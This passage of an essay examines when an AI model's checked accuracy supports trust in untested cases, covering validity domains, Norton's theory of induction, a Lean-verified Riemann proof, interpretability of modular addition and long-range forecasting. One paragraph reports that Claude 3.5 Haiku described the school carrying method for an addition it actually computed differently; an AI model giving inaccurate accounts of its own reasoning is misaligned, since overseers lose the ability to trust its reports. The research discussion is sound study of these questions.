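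Others want to map a model's area of applicability, the region where its measured accuracy can be expected to hold. Engineers need something like this when they use a model to search for the best design. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, mention a model that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. A search for the strongest mixture can end far from any tested one, at a point where the predicted strength is high only because of an error in the model.

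A validity domain keeps the search close to the data. It can be a box that contains the tested range of each ingredient, the convex hull, or the hull plus a fixed margin, since the hull alone may be too restrictive in many dimensions. It can also be defined by an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits separate it from the rest. Zhu and Burer build a hull from the inputs and outputs together, so a mixture and its predicted strength must be weighted averages of tested mixtures and their measured strengths, with the same weights for both. On test problems with known answers, this usually gave smaller errors at the chosen design than the existing methods.

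Even inside such a region, the sampling argument does not apply to cases picked by a search, because the search does not pick them at random. Suppose 10 of 10,000 possible mixtures are exceptionally strong. A model correctly rates all 10 as exceptional, but it also gives that rating to 1% of the others. It is right about 99% of the mixtures, but about 100 of its 110 recommendations are wrong. Random checks of all the mixtures would show the 99% accuracy and hide this problem, so people should check a random sample of the recommendations instead. The same applies to crystals, drug candidates and any other outputs chosen because a model rates them highly.

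### Facts that license an induction

Each of these guarantees depends on a fact that the checks don't establish, for instance that later cases come from the same process, that only the proportions have changed, or that λ is small. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2021) argues that all reasoning from known to unknown cases depends on such background facts, and that each domain has its own inductive logic, determined by its facts.

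Norton starts from the fact that the conclusion of an induction goes beyond its premises. If every past winter in some place was snowy, it doesn't follow that the next one will be. The inference is reasonable where the climate is stable but not where it is warming, so its justification depends on a fact about the climate. Norton then argues that no single fact could justify every induction, and concludes that "All induction is local." The best-known candidate for such a fact is John Stuart Mill's principle that nature is uniform. This is false if taken literally, because most things in the world vary. A looser version, that some things are uniform, gives no guidance because it doesn't specify which.

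Marie Curie could infer the crystal form of all radium chloride from a few specks because chemists already knew that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. She could not infer from the same specks that all samples were as small as hers. Both inferences generalize from a few samples to all of them, so their logical structure can't be what justifies the first.

The next number in the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. The four numbers fit all three rules, just as the three examples at the start fit both f₁ and f₂. Galileo found that the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7, and he added that the ratios are the same whatever interval one chooses. Doubling the interval adds neighbouring distances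 together. The odd numbers then give 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 24, or 1 : 3 : 6, so they don't keep the same ratios.

In general, Galileo's condition requires the distance covered in interval number t to be proportional to

tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ

for some positive number p. Since the second distance is three times the first, 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and p = 2, which gives the odd numbers without end. One fact about falling bodies and a single measured ratio thus settle the whole sequence. The licence ends where the fact does. A body falling through air approaches a steady speed, and the distances eventually become nearly equal.

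Norton also counts random sampling among the facts that can justify an induction. The hospital's bound of 0.3% holds because the checked scans were chosen at random. He distinguishes inductions that were reasonable but turned out wrong from those that had no support to begin with. A wrong label on one of the hospital's remaining scans would be the first kind of failure, while the model failing on scans from the new scanner would be the second, because the record gave no reason to expect it to work on them.

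*The Material Theory of Induction* considers the objection that people learn the facts that license an induction through other inductions, which need licensing facts of their own, and so on. Norton (2020) replies in *Author's responses* that inductive support is not a hierarchy, so no regress starts. This seems right as a description of science, where chemistry and crystallography support each other, but it is less helpful in a domain so new that few facts are known.

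Norton answers two other critics in the same responses. Alan Baker proposes treating a rule such as "all observed Fs were G, so the next one will be" as a default that counterexamples can override. Norton replies that the rule fails for most choices of F and G and seems reliable only because people pick examples that work. Job de Grefte holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. Norton answers that past reliability can't show that a process will stay reliable. The same objection applies to someone who trusts a model in a new field because it did well in old ones. Norton's theory has a similar gap, since he allows that an inference can be good even if the person making it can't name the fact that supports it, and that person has no way to tell a good inference from a lucky one.

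*The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction* offers a different reply by combining local rules for predicting events with Gerhard Schurz's defence of a universal method for choosing among predictors by their records so far. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, questions the further argument that this method selects ordinary induction in our world. Users of AI models can choose by record only while they keep finding out the correct answers, and the best available model may still be a bad one. They have no records to compare in a domain where nobody has checked any answers.

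### If the model interpolates, extrapolates or recombines

To rely on a model's interpolation, users need to know that the correct answers vary regularly between the known cases and that the model has learned this regularity. Estimating the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two is reasonable because temperature seldom jumps. The video models were also interpolating when they failed on balls with intermediate speeds, even though the law governing those balls is smooth.

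If a model extrapolates, its record applies fully to new cases that come from the same process as the checked ones. For cases from elsewhere, users need a fact that holds for both the checked cases and the new ones, as Galileo's did for short and long falls, and a reason to think that the model's function is consistent with it. Users of the weather model trained without strong cyclones had such a fact, since the laws of physics are the same for weak and strong storms, but they had no reason to think that the model's function was consistent with those laws.

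If a model recombines familiar parts, checking the parts separately is not enough to show that it gets the whole right, because errors compound and joining the parts can be a skill of its own. Testing a random sample of whole combinations gives a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds on combinations of that kind. For example, the 101 skills in Yu and colleagues' writing test form about 4.1 million sets of four, and GPT-4's success rate on a random sample of these sets is a fair estimate for all of them, including the untested ones. The estimate does not extend to sets of six, on which GPT-4 did much worse.

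This reasoning is hard to extend to discoveries. A test made of problems with known answers contains only problems that somebody has solved, so even a perfect score on 1,000 random questions from it puts no upper limit on how often a model is wrong about unsolved problems.

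## What can justify trust when no similar case has been checked?

Some answers can be trusted without a track record because they can be checked directly. If a stranger claims that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, no matter how the stranger found them or how often he has been wrong before. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on much the same grounds, although it was too long for anyone to read and an AI model had supplied key steps.

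### Twelve trillion zeros

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1 itself. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. Their positions determine how closely a smooth formula, the logarithmic integral li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. There are about 18 sextillion primes below 10²⁴. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976 limits the error of the estimate there to about 2.2 trillion.

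In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²*, Platt and Trudgian (2021) had already used computers to check more than twelve trillion zeros, and all of them had real part ½, as the hypothesis requires. But these were the lowest zeros, not a random sample, so they don't limit how many exceptions there could be higher up. Number theorists have good reason to distrust such records. Everywhere anyone has counted the primes up to x, li(x) slightly overestimates the count, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it also underestimates the count infinitely often. The first underestimate is probably near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

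### Seventeen million lines of code

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on fluid equations, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had worked on it for about six weeks. Anthropic described an earlier attempt with Claude that failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller result.

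Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov counted the points on a curve by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, unless it is zero everywhere. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

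N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, but this doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he uses a series of transformations instead, and he credits Claude with calculating how many the proof needs. He admits that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

He released code in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, instead of a written proof. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks it. According to Hindustan Times, the kernel works from basic logical axioms and, unlike a language model, is an older, strictly literal kind of software. Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest built the necessary tools,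 many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement written in the code. Whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis is a separate question, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes as one of translation. Nobody had to trust a translation by Alpöge or Claude, because Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In ordinary notation, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of s is ½. The condition s ≠ 1 is included because Lean's functions need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value even at s = 1. International Business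 Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement.

A programmer can also write code that assumes what it is meant to prove, either by adding the hypothesis itself as an axiom or by typing "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean will accept everything built on that assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that Alpöge's proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.

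The remaining worry was the software. Lean files can run their own programs while they compile, so the checkers worked on an inert export that contained only the proof. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same export. Several separately written checkers then accepted it, one in 28 minutes and another in just over three. Mint (2026) adds that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Agreement among these checkers is stronger evidence than agreement among the weather networks, which had all learned from the same incomplete data.

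On 21 November, the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. Some of Sutherland's checks were still running the next day, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis, but the library also proves a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the experts think everything has held up, although a claim that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis drew a lot of attention online.

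### A rival draft and a prize

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it without AI for almost twelve years. *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, in Rzeczpospolita, reports that Masullo was aiming at a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months and thought well of it so far, according to *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026). Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Page 522 still had a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Vakil declined to say whether even the strategy was correct.

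Masullo's draft had a specialist author and a careful expert reader. These are the usual grounds for confidence, but they turned out to be weaker than a mechanical check of a proof that nobody understood. The comparison is a little unfair, since Masullo and Conrad had planned another year of work before publication.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, whose Millennium Prize Problems include the hypothesis, hasn't accepted either proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that it had not decided whether a proof made with AI could win, because the rules predate such systems, according to NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026). Individual mathematicians were quicker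 to judge. James Maynard told The New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### Correct, but is it new?

Mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone could say whether it recombined old ideas. The Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, as saying that "we just don't know what the proof is".

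The proof's length was a poor guide to its content. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this a joke, apologised, and admitted that the code was "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version that Claude had rewritten in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Volunteers had cut only about 8% by deleting unused code. Sernau and Claude unfolded the definitions, simplified across the whole proof and replaced some arguments. Rewriting this much would normally risk introducing mistakes, but the checkers tested the new version from scratch and accepted it.

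Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises the 15 steps in which Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one central idea is to build objects that are too highly divisible for their limited size. In a very simple case, a whole number between 0 and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be 0. Stepanov's polynomial creates a similar conflict, because its many repeated zeros require a high degree. At least this part of the argument is old, as number theorists have used the conflict between divisibility and size since the nineteenth century.

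Experts haven't gone much further. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work on the problem. Maynard said it was too early to distinguish new theory from existing techniques. Two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no independent reader has reviewed either in full.

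According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. A new connection would be combinational creativity by Boden's definitions, so the proof could meet Tao's expectation and still be a recombination.

### The October release

OpenAI had published a much more mixed collection on 6 October. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* counts manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 "significant results" without explaining the figure. The two counts are not interchangeable, and they may differ because some results take up more than one manuscript. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

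One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that for some number θ below 1, the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than θ. Riemann's own hypothesis is the case θ = ½. AI wrote a 199-page paper explaining the argument, and researchers soon recognised many of the ideas in it. Keating says people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put them together. The readable paper let researchers judge within weeks how new the argument was, which they could not do from the 17 million lines of verified code.

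Specialists could check a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs to estimate how many contain errors. That estimate wouldn't be enough for someone who wants to build on one particular theorem, because if the theorem is false, anything derived from it could be wrong too.

Formal checking can also cover only part of a proof. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's result to another family of functions. The code for the extension compiles, but it assumes three outside theorems as axioms. The kernel cannot check whether those axioms match the published theorems, so people still have to compare them.

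### Reading the rule from the weights

Most of what AI models produce can't be verified by a proof checker. But someone who knew the rule a model had learned could predict its behavior on untested cases. Researchers have found such rules in a few small networks, most famously one that learned modular addition.

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, here at 113, so that 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. Much later in training, it also got nearly all the others right. Its accuracy on the training pairs was almost perfect before and after this change, and so could not be used to tell which rule it was using.

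The researchers found that the final network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network finds the position of a sum with the help of the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

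Every term is 1 when c is correct. On a circle with k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, but with k = 41 it scores −0.65. Adding the terms from a few circles is therefore enough to separate the right answer from its neighbours. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the frequencies that the network used, its performance fell to chance, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved it.

This is excellent evidence about the untested pairs, although it wasn't needed, since a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in moments. The rule also doesn't extend to the number 500, because the network has no input for it. Understanding a network would be more valuable when there are too many possible inputs to test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such understanding to prove minimum accuracies for tiny transformers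 that pick the largest of several numbers. The main difficulty was that small irregularities in the weights add up in the proof and weaken the guarantee, even if they do no harm in practice.

People also cannot assume that another network trained on the same task uses the same rule. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method of modular addition.

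Researchers disagree about how language models do even ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circular representations of numbers in three medium-sized models and argue that the models add by a method like the one above. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead describe a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each cover some of the cases. If they are right, we can't use a single rule to predict what a model will do with unfamiliar numbers.

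Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't solve this, because its explanation can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It combined an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked, it described the school method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Yoon and colleagues found signals for repeated DNA inside a much stronger model. Those signals identify one ingredient of the enzyme discovery, but not the rule by which the model picked its candidates.

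### Letting people make the leap

If nobody can read the network's rule, people could supply one themselves. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in *Learning the prior* (2020). Normally, a network learns from old cases and its inductive bias decides what it does with new ones. Christiano would instead search for a hypothesis Z, a text that people can read, with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

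Here people judge how plausible Z is before seeing any data, and how likely Z makes each known answer yᵢ for the input xᵢ. Networks learn to predict these judgements, so that people don't have to make all of them. People then use the Z that scores best on these judgements to answer a random sample of the new cases, and a network trains on their answers. The remaining new cases come from the same process as that sample, so the network no longer has to generalise from the old cases to the new ones.

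Suppose a model learns to detect a disease from 2,000 scans at one hospital, then has to detect it in scans from a second. In most of the first hospital's scans of sick patients, the machine left a mark in the corner. The hypothesis "a dark patch means disease" gives each correct label a probability of 99%, and "a corner mark means disease" gives it 99.5%. The data favour the corner mark by (0.995/0.99)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 24,000 to 1. A doctor will still choose the dark patch if, before seeing the scans, she considered it a million times more plausible, but not if she considered it only a thousand times more plausible. A better hypothesis might include both and attribute the mark to a habit of the first hospital.

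Random checks can then show how often the network agrees with people who use Z, but not that Z is true. In a difficult field, Z may also be far too long to read, and Christiano suggests that AI systems could help people judge it. Alpöge's code was too long to read too, but the kernel could check every line. No comparable check exists for the plausibility of a hypothesis. A search for the highest-rated text might also find one that merely persuades its judges.

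A simpler way to deal with unfamiliar cases is to keep checking a random share of the model's answers during use and train it on the corrections. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) discusses when this is enough. Suppose people check 1% of the answers, and the model gets every case of some new kind wrong. On average, the first error they catch will be the hundredth it makes. If the model needs twenty corrected examples to learn the new kind, it will make about 2,000 errors before it learns. That is tolerable if the errors are mislabelled photographs, but not if a single error can kill a patient.

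### From easy problems to hard ones

People can often check answers to easy problems but not to hard ones, so they would like training on easy problems to carry over to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained open language models on easy questions, such as primary-school science, and tested them on hard ones, up to university level. These models often did about as well as models trained on hard questions. The hard training data also cost more and contained more mistakes. Most of the models' knowledge presumably came from their earlier training, and the easy questions may have taught them mainly what kind of answer to give.

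A model's ability to judge solutions may carry over to harder problems better than its ability to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to evaluate solutions to the easier problems in a mathematics collection, then used it to select among solutions to the harder ones. With 1,024 candidate solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion weights scored 52.5% on a test with problems of all levels, although people had supplied guidance only for the easier ones.

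More recent results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) rated the difficulty of questions by the successes and failures of thousands of models instead of by human opinion. It found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains across the whole range. This fits two other results. In OMEGA, training carried over to harder logic puzzles much better than to harder geometry problems, and He, Li and colleagues found that training on single programming operations did little for long sequences of them. How well training carries over seems to depend on what makes a problem hard. For example, a long sequence of operations requires the skill of combining them, while a question about an obscure fact requires no new skill.

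All these experiments also require correct answers to score the models, so somebody has already solved the problems, even if they are hard for a model or a pupil. Success on them is therefore only indirect evidence about problems nobody has solved, and the kernel remains the stronger support for a proof.

### Forecasts for decades ahead

A forecast for 2050 has no kernel to check it either, and its outcome will not be known for a long time. Even short forecasts are hard to judge one at a time. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If the Riemann proof counts, an event they thought unlikely happened, but about one in ten of the events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should happen. Telling whether such events happen 10% or 20% of the time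 takes about a hundred resolved forecasts. Someone who makes five twenty-year forecasts a year needs two decades to make a hundred and two more to see them all resolved.

People can immediately check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, at least one number must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran many checks of this kind and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate on questions with known outcomes. They also published a set of questions that will resolve in 2028, so that others can see whether this holds over longer periods. Passing the simplest of these checks doesn't show that forecasts are useful, since a model could pass by giving every event and its opposite a 50% chance.

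Knowing the rule can help more, provided the rule is outside the network. For example, a population forecast can start from the fact that the thirty-year-olds of 2046 are the ten-year-olds of 2026, minus deaths and plus net migration. A reader can see that this part of the forecast is fairly safe and that the predicted number of births in 2046 is much less so. A language model could write out such a calculation instead of giving only a number, and people could then judge the calculation's assumptions without understanding the model.

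A model trained and tested on questions that resolve within months can do well on them and still make unreliable long-term forecasts. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of an upheaval that makes old patterns useless. The chance of one during a three-month test is under 1%, so a model that doesn't account for upheavals will rarely score worse because of it. Over twenty years the chance is 46%. People could correct for this with a hypothesis about how often upheavals happen, as in Christiano's proposal, but they would have to base it on history because the three-month tests contain hardly any upheavals.
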